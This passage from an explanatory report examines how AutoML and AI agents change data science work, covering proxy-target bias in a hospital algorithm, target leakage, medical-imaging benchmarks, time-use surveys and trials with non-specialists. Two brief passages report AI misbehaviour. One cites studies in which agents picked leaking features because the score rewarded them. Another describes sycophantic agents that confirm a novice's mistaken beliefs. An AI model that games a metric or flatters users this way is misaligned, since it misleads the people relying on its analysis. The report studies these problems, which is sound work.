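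*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) describes a service provider that had been messaging every customer whose retention score (the predicted likelihood of staying) fell below 0.391. A new policy based on uplift picked only 6.47% of customers, and retention was 2.35% higher in relative terms than under the old rule. Customers with very low scores had reacted badly to the messages. Compared with messaging nobody, the new policy raised retention by about 3.9%, which implies that the old rule had raised it by roughly 1.5%.

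Newer agents can take over part of this. Much has been written about uplift, so a language model asked an open question about reducing cancellations may well propose the experiment, and estimating uplift from the results is ordinary modelling work. There is little evidence on how often agents propose such experiments unprompted, because benchmarks such as MLE-bench fix the target in advance. Someone still has to run the experiment to produce the data, and a manager has to agree to give discounts to people who would have stayed anyway.

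### Targets that stand in for something else

Sometimes nobody has recorded the quantity that matters, so the data scientist trains the model on a stand-in, called a proxy. A well-known proxy failure comes from American hospitals, which use commercial software to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The product did not use race as a feature. It ranked patients by their predicted medical costs for the following year, and the hospital automatically put forward the top 3% for the programme.

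The product predicted costs well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost nearly the same, averaging $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%. But at the threshold for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to care and to how the health system treats them. Accurate cost forecasts therefore understated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation that removed the gap in illness, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

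Better optimisation would not have helped. If two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $9,000 next year and the other only $7,200 because the nearest clinic is two hours away, a perfect cost model ranks the second patient lower. Searching over more features could even make the selection worse, since distance to the clinic helps predict cost but may have little to do with illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of inputs affects who is selected in the same health-care case.

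Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on two thirds of the data, changing only the target. In the remaining third, they looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
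| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models also predicted the other two models' targets reasonably well, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the bias. Yet the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company to replace the target with an index combining cost and health, which removed 84% of the bias without changing the features or the training process.

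This is strong evidence that the target matters more than the search, but weak evidence that experts choose targets well, because specialists had chosen cost as the target. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten of the most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost. The hospital prompted doctors to consider every patient above the 55th percentile of predicted risk and gave them information from the patient's records, but the doctors corrected only a little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians each lacked a different piece of the knowledge needed to notice the problem.

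Software can do some of this checking. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents a method called AEquity. It compared the same three targets using the records of only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and identified the least biased one. An agent that writes pipelines could run such a test on every project. In that study, though, people listed the candidate targets and chose to compare patients by race.

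Choosing a measure of fairness is a separate decision. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) lists several measures, such as selecting equal shares of each group or making errors equally often in each. It warns against applying them mechanically, because patient populations and the consequences of errors differ between settings. Some of the measures conflict, so a model cannot satisfy all of them at once. A language model can explain the trade-off, but the people who run the programme have to decide whether it exists to treat illness or to save money.

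### Features that give away the answer

Choosing the data also takes judgement, because some columns should be left out. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, mention a case of target leakage in which a study predicted high blood pressure using the patient's blood-pressure drugs as a feature. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patient records, 300 patients have high blood pressure, and 240 of them take a drug for it. Seven of the other 700 take the same drug for another reason. A model that looks only at the drug column is right for 933 of the 1,000 patients. Cross-validation gives a similar score, because the held-out patients come from the same records. But the clinic needs the model for people without a diagnosis, who are not yet taking the drug, and the model misses all 60 untreated patients with high blood pressure in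 the records.

The drug column would be acceptable in a model that predicts strokes among patients already under treatment. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that judging a feature takes knowledge of the field and depends on the problem, so instead of listing forbidden features, they recommend that researchers justify each one they use.

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers with leakage in 17 scientific fields. By May 2024, their updated list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts are minimums because they cover only papers that other researchers had checked, usually without looking at the code, and they don't show what share of all papers have leakage. Several prominent papers on predicting civil wars, for example, had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression,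 a simple statistical method that is decades old. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, the complex models were no longer substantively better.

AutoML would prevent many of these errors. The 2024 list draws on 41 reviews, 14 of which report papers with no separate test data. An AutoML system holds out data by default. Other common errors, such as selecting features on the full dataset, are also mechanical. Only seven of the reviews report papers whose models used features they should not have had.

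Automated search has trouble excluding leaking features, which contain information from after the moment of prediction, because it keeps whatever raises its score. *LeakBench* (2026) tested this on clinical prediction tasks, using an artificial dataset and real hospital records, including one set of 430,000 admissions. Simple forward selection, which uses no language model and adds whichever feature improves the validation score, picked leaking features. Agents built on four locally run language models did so in all eight tests. Agents built on two families of hosted models, tested in August 2026, also chose leaking features when the score rewarded them.

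The same experiment also supports the case for agents. When a checking program identified the offending features, a hosted agent removed the serious leakage and passed all six checks, up from half. The agent relied on knowledge that people had supplied by turning a clinical guideline into code.

How well an agent could manage without such a checker depends on the table. If every value has a time stamp, a program can reject anything later than the cut-off date, as Featuretools does. If a column called "status" has no time stamp, whether it leaks depends on when the hospital's staff fill it in. An agent may find this in the documentation, or it can ask. The person who answers could be a ward clerk, so the need for this information doesn't necessarily keep a data scientist employed. Specialists don't reliably spot leaks either, as the 648 papers and the flawed tasks in MLE-bench show.

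### Medical images

Agents also struggle in fields with their own data formats and working practices. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) tested three agents on 20 tasks from 10 medical image analysis competitions on the Grand Challenge website. The tasks cover CT and MRI scans, X-rays, ultrasound and microscope images. The agents, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, had all done well on MLE-bench. They used GPT-5 as the language model and had 24 hours per task on a machine with a fast graphics processor. They received the task description, labelled training images, unlabelled test images, a sample submission and the scoring program.

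Kenia and colleagues compared each agent with the ten best human entries, or with as many as were available. An agent below all of these scored at the 0th percentile even if it beat weaker entrants, so this scale is much harsher than MLE-bench's, which uses the whole leaderboard. The average percentiles were 9.05 for AIDE, 4.53 for ML-Master and 12.15 for R&D-Agent. Of the 60 attempts, 35 either failed to produce a usable submission or landed at the 0th percentile.

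The raw scores show that the harsh scale is only part of the explanation. Each task below has its own measure, and higher is always better.

| Task | AIDE | ML-Master | R&D-Agent | Human competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline stroke damage on MRI scans | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Improve low-quality ultrasound images | 0.11 | 0.13 | Failed | 0.91 |
| Locate a ring of arteries in the brain on CT scans | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
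| Rate the quality of CT images | 2.62 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.74 |

The Dice score for stroke damage is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by their combined size. A score of 1 means the outlines are identical, and 0.04 means they barely overlap. The agents came closest to people on the CT quality task, the only one that required just a simple table of predictions.

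Preparing the images is part of the difficulty. CT scanners record density on a scale from about -1,000 for air to above 1,000 for dense bone, but radiologists looking at brain tissue usually view only the range from 0 to 80. Converting the full scale to 256 shades of grey leaves about ten for the brain. Kenia and colleagues blame the agents' failures on a lack of this kind of experience and on engineering problems. Pathology slides are so large that they must be cut into patches, and scans differ in the distance between their slices. The agents often overlooked nnU-Net, a free, widely used program that configures itself for medical images. They typically used only 10 to 20% of the graphics memory and ran one experiment at a time.

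Agents could fall short even when given the right method. On ten medical tasks from MLE-bench, Kenia and colleagues gave the agents the winners' descriptions of their solutions, without the code. AIDE's score rose from 0.807 to 0.910 on one task, where the human score was 0.973, and fell from 0.366 to zero on another. More time did not reliably help either. On four ReX-MLE tasks, tripling the limit to 72 hours raised R&D-Agent's average percentile from 25 to 33, but AIDE's fell from about 16 to 6.

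The choice of language model mattered more than Kenia and colleagues' conclusions suggest. On the stroke task, ML-Master scored 0.00 with GPT-5, 0.46 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.65 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Even 0.65 reached only the 25th percentile, but such a large gain from changing only the language model suggests that the models' skill limited the results, and the models tested date from 2025.

Agents have since become better at using other people's methods, as the 2026 results of Jin and colleagues and of Pro² Agent show. The gap on ReX-MLE has probably narrowed, but neither result is from that benchmark, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

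In *Agentic data science with marimo pair*, Eric Ma, a data scientist who works with biological data, describes using an agent in a live notebook to build a viewer during a talk. The viewer showed the effects of mutations on a protein's three-dimensional structure, with a slider to hide those below a chosen level of activity. Building it took about twenty minutes, and would have taken Ma days two years earlier. Ma already knew which picture would be useful and how to judge whether it was right. In *Agents amplify expertise and ignorance*, Ma (2026) concluded that the agent had made Ma's years of experience count for more, and advised people who want more from such tools to become experts in a field. This is one expert's view of their own work, without a comparison, but like the results on medical images, it suggests that agents are reducing the work of writing code faster than the work of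 deciding what the code should do to the data.

### Who answers for the model

In banking and medicine, regulators expect people to answer for models. Influential guidance from US bank regulators in 2011 called on banks to have their models validated by people who had not built them, knew enough to challenge the design and had the standing to get it changed. Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models to make a senior manager responsible for model risk. The European Union's medical device law, which covers diagnostic software, requires manufacturers to have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, whose duties include making sure the technical documentation is kept current.

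A validator of a lending model asks about the decisions that came before the search, such as why the target counts a loan as bad after 90 days of missed payments instead of 30. The validator also asks how the bank knows the model works for people it used to refuse, since it has repayment data only for the applicants it accepted. Constraints can also rule out the model with the best score. US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, which is easier with a small decision tree than with a hundred stacked models. The music company faces few such rules for its churn model, so this limit affects some industries far more than others.

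Agents can do much of the work that a person must sign off on. They can retrain the model from scratch, test it on unusual cases, draft the documentation and, as in *LeakBench*, act on the results of an audit. The rules generally do not set how many hours a validator must spend, so one person with good software may be able to answer for more models than before. But thin supervision is risky. In the health-care case, the doctors who considered the higher-scoring patients barely corrected the bias. If the same language model builds a pipeline and checks it, it may miss the same errors both times, which would weaken the independence that bank regulators wanted.

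Regulators can loosen approval requirements for model updates. Final guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration in December 2024 describes how a manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan of specified changes to an AI-based medical device, such as retraining it on new data. Updates that stay within the plan then do not need a new application. The manufacturer's staff still have to write the plan, set the tests that a retrained model must pass, and deal with the consequences if the model harms a patient.

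## How many hours AutoML saves data scientists

Choosing and tuning models, the work that software now does best, takes about a fifth of a data scientist's time, so even an AutoML system that did it instantly would shorten a typical project by no more than that. An agent that also joins and cleans the data can save more time, but someone has to check its work, and few studies have measured how long that takes.

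### Where the time goes

Articles about data science often say that data scientists spend 80% of their time preparing data. In *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data?*, Dodds (2020) traced the figure from an IBM product page to a Harvard Business Review article, an IBM blog post, and finally a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, which sold data cleaning and labelling services.

CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report* (2016) charts what data scientists spend the most time doing, with 60% for cleaning and organising data and 19% for collecting it. According to the text beside the chart, three out of five respondents spent the most time on cleaning. On that reading, 79% of respondents named one of the two activities as their biggest, but the chart does not measure how many hours either one took. Someone who spends 30% of the week cleaning data and less on any other activity would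 count towards the 60%. Angela Guess, quoting a Forbes article by Gil Press, puts the number of respondents at about 80 and gives the percentages as shares of working time, which is how the figure spread.

Some older sources support a high number. The New York Times wrote in 2014 that data scientists spend 50 to 80% of their time collecting and preparing data, based on interviews and expert estimates. In a 2003 poll by the data mining newsletter KDnuggets, 64% of 187 respondents said cleaning and preparation took more than 60% of project time. But the figure is used loosely. *AutoDS* (Wang, Andres and colleagues, 2021) applies it in one place to data preparation alone and in another to preparation plus trying out algorithms.

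Researchers who asked people to divide up their whole working time got lower figures for preparation. Munson, in *A Study on the Importance of and Time Spent on Different Modeling Steps*, asked 57 practitioners in 2010 and early 2011 about one project each. Their answers included colleagues' work but not the time when only the computer was working. Munson also reproduces an earlier survey of 265 data miners by the consultancy Rexer Analytics. Business Over Broadway's *How do Data Professionals Spend their Time on Data Science Projects?* (2019) summarises a large Kaggle survey from 2018. Anaconda, a distributor of Python software for data science, published comparable figures in its *2020 State of Data Science* and *2022 State of Data Science*. In the modelling column below, the 2020 figure comes from a press report, *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists' Time, Survey Finds*. The 2022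 figure is Anaconda's total for selecting, training and deploying models (26%), less the 9% that VentureBeat's *What are data scientists' biggest concerns?* gives for deployment.

| Survey | Respondents | Collecting and preparing data | Choosing and training models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rexer Analytics, before 2011 | 265 | 36% | 20% |
| Munson, 2010–11 | 57 | 40% | 14% |
| Kaggle, 2018 | Over 23,000 | About 40% | 20% |
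| Anaconda, 2020 | Nearly 2,400 | 45% | About 23% |
| Anaconda, 2022 | 1,966 | 38% | About 17% |

All of these are people's own estimates, and the categories differ. Munson's figure for modelling includes posing the problem, which AutoML systems leave to people. Dodds read the same Kaggle survey as showing only 11% for gathering data and 15% for cleaning it. Still, the share for modelling is between 14% and 23% in five surveys over more than a decade.

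Projects vary widely around these averages. Only four of Munson's 57 respondents spread their time at all evenly. Most projects needed a lot of time for one or two steps and 5% or less for another, so the same tool could save many hours on one project and almost none on another.

Data analysts, who build fewer models, also report spending less than 80% of their time collecting and preparing data. *2025 State of Data Analysts in the Age of AI* (2025), a survey of 1,400 analysts by the software company Alteryx, found that they spent six hours a week preparing and cleaning data. ITPro gives the average as 10.57 hours with data collection included, about a quarter of a 40-hour week.

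Dodds also objects to treating data preparation as wasted time, because people learn what the data mean by working through them. For example, an analyst would usually discover while cleaning the listening logs that a day of zeros was a server outage. Software that shortens cleaning may therefore leave analysts with questions to answer later.

### From a share of the work to time saved

Let the original project take 1 unit of time. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the rest still takes $1-p$ and the faster part takes $p/s$, so the new time is

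$$T = 1 - p + \frac{p}{s}$$

and the time saved is $1 - T = p\,(1 - 1/s)$. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole program. The table applies it to a 40-hour project. The surveys support a value of about 0.2 for modelling, but the other inputs are illustrative.

| Case | $p$ | $s$ | New time | Time saved | Hours left of 40 |
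|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling becomes ten times faster | 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 | 18% | 32.8 |
| Modelling takes no time at all | 0.2 | Unlimited | 0.80 | 20% | 32 |
| An agent also speeds up preparation | 0.7 | 3 | 0.53 | 47% | 21.3 |

In the last case, $p$ consists of 40% for preparing data, 20% for modelling and 10% for other steps such as drawing charts. A threefold speed-up over most of the project saves far more time than an unlimited speed-up of the modelling alone. Agents therefore matter more for working hours than the rise in leaderboard scores for tabular models.

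The parts of a project are unlikely to speed up equally. If modelling became ten times faster and preparation only twice as fast, the project would take 0.4 + 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.62 of the original time, a saving of 38%. Some work may not speed up at all. Rahman and Bhuiyan (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, reviewed 45 agents and found that most neglected business understanding, deployment and monitoring.

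The value of $s$ also has to account for the time people spend giving instructions, checking the result and correcting it. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to write code that would have taken a data scientist five hours, and the data scientist then spends two hours checking it. The speed-up is 300 minutes divided by 130, or about 2.3, compared with 30 if only the agent's time is counted.

### The AutoDS experiment

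Wang, Andres and their colleagues at IBM ran one of the few controlled experiments on AutoML and working time. They recruited 30 professional data scientists with an average of 3.5 years' experience from a multinational IT company and randomly assigned them to two groups of 15. Everyone had up to 30 minutes to build the best model they could to predict heart disease from 303 patient records with 13 features each.

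One group used AutoDS, a system where users upload a table, confirm the type of prediction and receive up to eight finished models ranked by score. Users can also export each model's code to edit it. The other group wrote Python in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. The researchers had already loaded the data and necessary libraries into the notebook and added an outline of sections and a list of five suggested algorithms.

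| | With AutoDS | With a notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first model or models | About 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time spent searching the web | 0.9 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| Models examined or tried | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| People who made an error | 0 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| ROC-AUC of the final model | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Confidence in the final model, out of 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The errors may be the most useful finding. Some people in the notebook group forgot to hold out data and reported the score on the training patients, a mistake that AutoML systems prevent by default. Others reported the wrong measure, which is careless but does not make the model worse. The notebook group's ROC-AUC covers only the eight people who made no error. If those who made errors were also weaker modellers, the true gap in quality was larger than 0.02.

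The time saved was much smaller than the first row suggests. People with AutoDS had their models after about 5 minutes but spent 29 minutes on the task on average. They spent almost 10 minutes studying the ranking and about 4 looking into individual models. Those who examined the results for longer tended to submit better models. Seven of the 15 edited the exported code. Two of them improved their score, two made it slightly worse and three gave up their changes. The fastest person in the experiment used a notebook, finished in 17.9 minutes and scored 0.923, above the AutoDS average.

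AutoDS users were less confident in their models even though the models were better. Wang and colleagues suggest that people in the notebook group trusted their models more because they had put their own work into them. AutoDS users distrusted the particular model more than the tool. Their trust in systems of this kind rose from 2.7 to 3.5 out of 5 after they used AutoDS, and all 15 wanted to use it in their daily work. But a data scientist who doubts a model will spend time checking it before deployment, which reduces the time saved.

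The task was also far simpler than a real project. The table was small and clean, and the researchers had already chosen the target and the measure of success. In pilot sessions, data scientists finished within 12 minutes and needed no more than ten lines of code. Wang and colleagues point out that acquiring and curating data are bigger problems in practice, and they warn readers against quoting their result as a 300% rise in productivity. If modelling took 20% of a project and became three times faster, as the first row suggests, the formula would give a saving of 13% of the project's time. The comparison is also dated, because a coding agent can now write the ten lines in seconds.

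### How much automation practitioners wanted

People's wish to stay involved also limits the hours AutoML saves. In *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 217 people at one IT company who had worked on data science projects. For each of ten stages, from gathering requirements to making decisions with the model, respondents reported the level of automation they had and the level they wanted.

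Most respondents had no automation and wanted more. Averaged over the stages, 42% preferred a system that makes suggestions while a person directs the work, 22% preferred a system that directs the work itself, and 14% wanted full automation. Data scientists were more cautious about automation than business experts and non-technical staff, who often wanted the technical stages fully automated. Demand for full automation was highest for deployment and low for gathering requirements, which respondents in every role wanted to keep fairly manual.

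The survey is weak evidence about what companies will do. Respondents volunteered through the company's chat channels in May 2020, only 75 completed every question, and few could have had much experience with the tools. Data scientists also have a personal stake in the answer. A manager who pays for their time may accept more automation than the data scientists would choose, especially now that agents have become much more capable.

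The wider literature mostly agrees that AutoML saves time but seldom measures how much. Of the 162 sources that Quaranta and colleagues reviewed, 20 (half of them academic) reported higher productivity, some without evidence. Seven praised the tools for rapid prototyping, which quickly shows whether a prediction is feasible. That can save weeks on a project that would have failed, but it saves less on one that goes ahead, because the prototype still needs data feeds, checks and approval. Nine sources found that the tools worked poorly in complex situations.

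### Agents and the cost of checking

For recent agents, most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, and the best controlled trials concern software developers. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, contrasts two of these trials. In a 2023 trial, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a small, well-defined task in 56% less time. In the other, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025. The report on the second trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), describes using a simulated coin flip to decide, for most tasks, whether the developer could use AI. The slowdown was 20% without 25 early tasks that the researchers had assigned by a different method. Tools have improved so much since these trials that neither number applies to 2026 tools, but the trials are still a useful warning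 that the type of task can reverse the result.

Lijo's main point is that timing a task with and without the tool can overstate the saving, because some of the time has only moved from writing to reading, or from the author to whoever finds the author's mistake. At the music company, for example, an analyst with an agent might finish the customer table in one hour instead of five. If a colleague then needs three hours to discover that the table counts each family account four times, the company has saved one hour rather than the four measured on the analyst's task.

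Surveys of time saved rarely make this distinction. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (August 2026), a quarter of workers who had used AI that week thought they would have needed less than one extra hour without it, and 31% said one to two hours. In the consultancy BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 48% of frontline data science and analytics staff who use AI regularly reported saving at least eight hours a week, a fifth of a 40-hour week. Both surveys could be right, because the Census figures cover all occupations and include many people who use AI only occasionally. Both also rely on workers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI.

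Data analysts spend as much as six hours a week validating AI output, according to *2026 State of the Data Analyst* (2026) by Alteryx, which sells analytics software. Channel Post MEA's *65% of Analysts Say AI Works Best When the Logic is Managed*, an article on the same research, gives nearly four hours for validating and correcting the output. It is unclear whether analysts subtract these hours when they estimate the time AI saves them.

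*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, found that 18% mentioned the work of verifying output, which sometimes took more time than the agent saved, and 21% mentioned the work of prompting and steering. Its question about hours saved left out the time people spent on AI-generated material from colleagues. Of 74 engineers who described the agent's main value, 31% named speed on their usual tasks, and 30% named help with unfamiliar code, subjects or technologies. These answers suggest why savings are hard to define, since someone who uses an agent for a task they would never have attempted benefits without saving any hours.

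*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports how one researcher spent their time on a project in which agents wrote exam questions. The agents did all the writing, but the researcher still spent about 80 hours on the project over ten days. Of those, 42 went to building the pipeline and keeping it running, 12 to designing the evaluation and analysing the results, and 10 to obtaining and formatting data. Nobody did the same project without agents, so the total saving is unknown.

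Fourteen of the 18 data visualisation practitioners interviewed for *Vibe Analysis* (2026) said language models made them more efficient. One said they could do more in less time, but that their work had shifted from coding to prompting and selecting what was useful.

Robin Linacre, who develops Splink, an open-source program for finding records that refer to the same person, gives a more detailed account. Linacre (2026), in *Data Science in the Age of AI*, recalls that the daily work looked much the same in 2013 and 2023, but reports having barely written a line of code in the past year. The post estimates what several tasks would have taken by hand:

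| Task given to an agent | Linacre's estimate without an agent | How Linacre or the agent could check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Update Splink's examples and documentation to a new version | Over a week | The old and new versions give the same answers |
| Make Splink run in a web browser | At least a month | Not described; Linacre calls the result heavily experimental |
| Develop a new rule for judging whether two names sound alike | Two weeks or more | Test pairs of words, some from a pronunciation dictionary |

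The browser version took fewer than ten prompts, and the research on names took about 20. These are large savings, but Linacre does not record the hours spent on prompting and review, and chose the examples to show the most effective ways of using agents. Most of the examples are closer to software engineering than to building a predictive model for a business.

Linacre attributes the savings to the agent's ability to test its own work, and says a stronger test makes it safe to delegate a larger task. In another example, an agent translated a function from Java to C++ and compared the two versions on thousands of words, which left little for a person to check. A data scientist could delegate tuning the music company's churn model in the same way, because the agent can test the model on held-out customers. The customer table has no such test, so someone who knows the business would have to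 read through the agent's joins and definitions.

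## Whether people without data science training can take over the work

Whoever checks the music company's customer table has to know how the company treats family accounts and free trials, and someone in marketing may know this better than a data scientist. If software does the statistics and writes the code, that person might build the churn model too. The evidence so far suggests that people without data science training can do much of the coding with AI. They do less well at building predictive models, and they often can't tell when a result is wrong.

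### The claim that business experts can fill the gap

*Rethinking AI talent strategy as automated machine learning comes of age*, published by the consultancy McKinsey during the COVID-19 pandemic, made an influential version of the claim that people without data science training can take over the work. It describes data scientists as scarce and expensive. One retail conglomerate offered salaries up to 20% above the market rate to attract the 30 or more it needed. McKinsey advised companies to put part of their recruiting effort into training their own business experts to use AutoML. It estimated that demand for these "AutoML practitioners" over the next five years would be about twice the demand for data scientists.

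A non-specialist is an analyst or business expert who knows the company's data or its field but has no training in framing, building and checking predictive models. Trade writers often call such a person a "citizen data scientist". The definition covers a biochemist in drug research, one of McKinsey's examples, and a marketing analyst who queries databases every day, but not a software engineer who learned modelling on the job. Some non-specialists write code and others never have, and this difference affects how much they gain from AI.

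McKinsey gives some encouraging examples. A North American retailer retrained several hundred employees to sort customers into groups with an AutoML product, which data scientists had done before. The retailer saved hundreds of thousands of dollars in data preparation. A manufacturer gave about 200 process engineers and line managers five days of training, then coached them on their own projects. These examples are limited evidence, however, because McKinsey doesn't name the companies or compare the resulting models with those of specialists.

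McKinsey also listed five questions about a project and advised using a trained data scientist if the answer to any of them is yes. The table applies these questions to two projects at the music company.

| McKinsey's question | Ranking customers by their risk of leaving | Choosing who gets a discount |
|---|---|---|
| Is this something other than a standard prediction task? | No | Yes |
| Does it need rich and complex data? | Yes, if it uses the listening logs | Yes, if it uses the listening logs |
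| Could the data be biased? | Probably not | Yes, if staff chose who got earlier discounts |
| Does it need deeper statistics, such as working out cause and effect? | No | Yes |
| Would a gain of 1 or 2% in accuracy matter much? | Probably not | Probably not |

A non-specialist could build the ranking from the profiles and payment records, but the discounts need a data scientist. However, a marketing manager may ask for the ranking when the company needs the discount project. McKinsey accepts that sorting projects in this way takes experienced analytics staff, so a company that follows its advice still needs at least one specialist at the start of each project.

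### The Boston Consulting Group trial

The best direct test of the claim is a randomised trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), run by its research institute with Boston University and OpenAI. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports that 986 of the firm's consultants signed up and half were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, with a short training in how to prompt it for technical problems. The control group learned to use Google and programming help sites such as Stack Overflow. The analysis covers the 487 consultants who finished their tasks (480 in BCG's own account). As a benchmark, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI.

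Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three:

- **Cleaning data.** Write Python code to clean and merge two datasets about customers and orders, and find the five customers with the highest average for a given period.
- **Checking statistics.** Find the mistakes in a plan for a model that predicts whether a couple will take out a mortgage, interpret charts of a model's errors, and calculate a probability.
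- **Building a predictive model.** Use the results of past international football matches to estimate how predictable each match was, as the basis for an investment strategy.

The designers made sure that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, would get each task wrong if a consultant simply handed it over. The table shows how far each group's average score fell below the data scientists' average.

| Task | Control group | Group with ChatGPT | Gain from ChatGPT |
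|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | 63 points below | 14 points below | 49 points |
| Checking statistics | 32 points below | 12 points below | 20 points |
| Building a predictive model | 43 points below | 26 points below | 18 points |

(Because of rounding, the last gain is a point off the difference between the two scores beside it.) On data cleaning, the assisted consultants' score was statistically indistinguishable from the data scientists', and they finished about 10% faster. Even those who had never written code reached 84% of the benchmark. BCG notes that consultants routinely clean data with no-code tools, so they knew what a correct result should look like.

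The prediction task had no single right answer, so Wiles and colleagues scored each consultant by the distance from the closest answer a data scientist had given. A valid but unusual model would have scored badly. The 26-point gap shows how much the consultants' answers differed from the specialists', and is a weaker measure of how well their models would predict new matches.

Consultants who used ChatGPT on this task were 15 percentage points more likely to choose a machine learning method and apply it properly. But BCG reports that they were also more likely than the control group to be misled, because ChatGPT tended to misinterpret the goal when they pasted in the whole task without breaking it into parts. BCG gives no figure for how often this happened.

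Previous coding experience made a large difference. Assisted consultants who described themselves as competent coders came within 5 points of the data scientists on data cleaning and statistics, although the statistics task involved no coding. On prediction they were 20 points behind. BCG suggests that coding teaches people to split a problem into parts that they can check. That is plausible, but the study didn't assign coding experience at random, and people who code may have studied more mathematics.

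The consultants did not learn the skills that ChatGPT had supplied. In a final test without it, the assisted group did no better than the other group on five technical questions, such as the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses. They had used the tool for only a few hours, and nobody had told them there would be a test, so regular use might teach people more.

The assisted group also ended up with a less accurate idea of what ChatGPT could do. Wiles and colleagues asked both groups how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems, including choosing the best next move in a game of noughts and crosses. For the four problems it could not solve, the assisted group put its chances 5 to 10 points higher than the control group did. Consultants who were overconfident before the trial still gained a lot from the tool, though slightly less than the others.

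Several features of the trial limit what it can show about replacing data scientists. The consultants were volunteers at a firm that hires selectively, and about half of those who signed up did not finish. Participants were given the data, the goal and, for the cleaning task, detailed guidelines, so they did not have to decide what to predict or find the right tables. The data scientists also worked without AI, whereas a company choosing between the two groups today would give both the same tools.

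The trial took place in March and April 2024, and its results reflect the limits of GPT-4. A current agent could probably complete the cleaning task alone. For routine steps like that one, the consultants' 14-point gap has probably closed, and a non-specialist's ability to notice when the code does the wrong thing matters more than their ability to get it written.

### Newer experiments

A more recent trial suggests that AI helps people most with work close to their own. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which took place at a large British firm that Fortune (2026) identifies as the financial technology company IG. Participants planned and wrote articles for the company's website, and were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI tool built for the purpose. The specialists were web analysts who write such articles regularly.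 Marketing staff came from a neighbouring occupation, and data scientists and software developers from a distant one. The tool closed the gap with the specialists more fully for marketing staff than for the technical staff, and helped more with planning than with writing.

The data scientists were the outsiders here, so the result applies to their own jobs only by analogy. If it does apply, a business analyst who already works with tables and averages would get further with a churn model than a brand manager would. The Boston Consulting Group results for people who could already code are consistent with this.

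Language models can also mislead beginners by agreeing with them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studies how this tendency, known as sycophancy, affects novices solving machine learning problems. Beginners have little basis for doubting bad advice because it is difficult to predict how a change in settings will affect a model's score. Suppose a marketing analyst at the music company believes that age drives cancellations and asks an agent to confirm it. An agent that agrees too readily could build a model around KKBox's age column despite its impossible values. A data scientist would be more likely to check the column's values first.

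Few experiments have tested non-specialists using AutoML itself. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) compared a chat interface with programming in AutoGluon, but its 15 participants included engineers and data scientists as well as students and educators. This group was too small and mixed to establish what a business expert could do.

### How companies used AutoML

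Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed 17 analysts and data scientists and 12 managers of data teams, in companies of all sizes, and found that AutoML was mostly a tool for specialists. Eight of the 29 used AutoML in their work or had teams that did, ten were experimenting with it, and eleven knew about it but had no plans to use it. Only one interviewee resembled a citizen data scientist.

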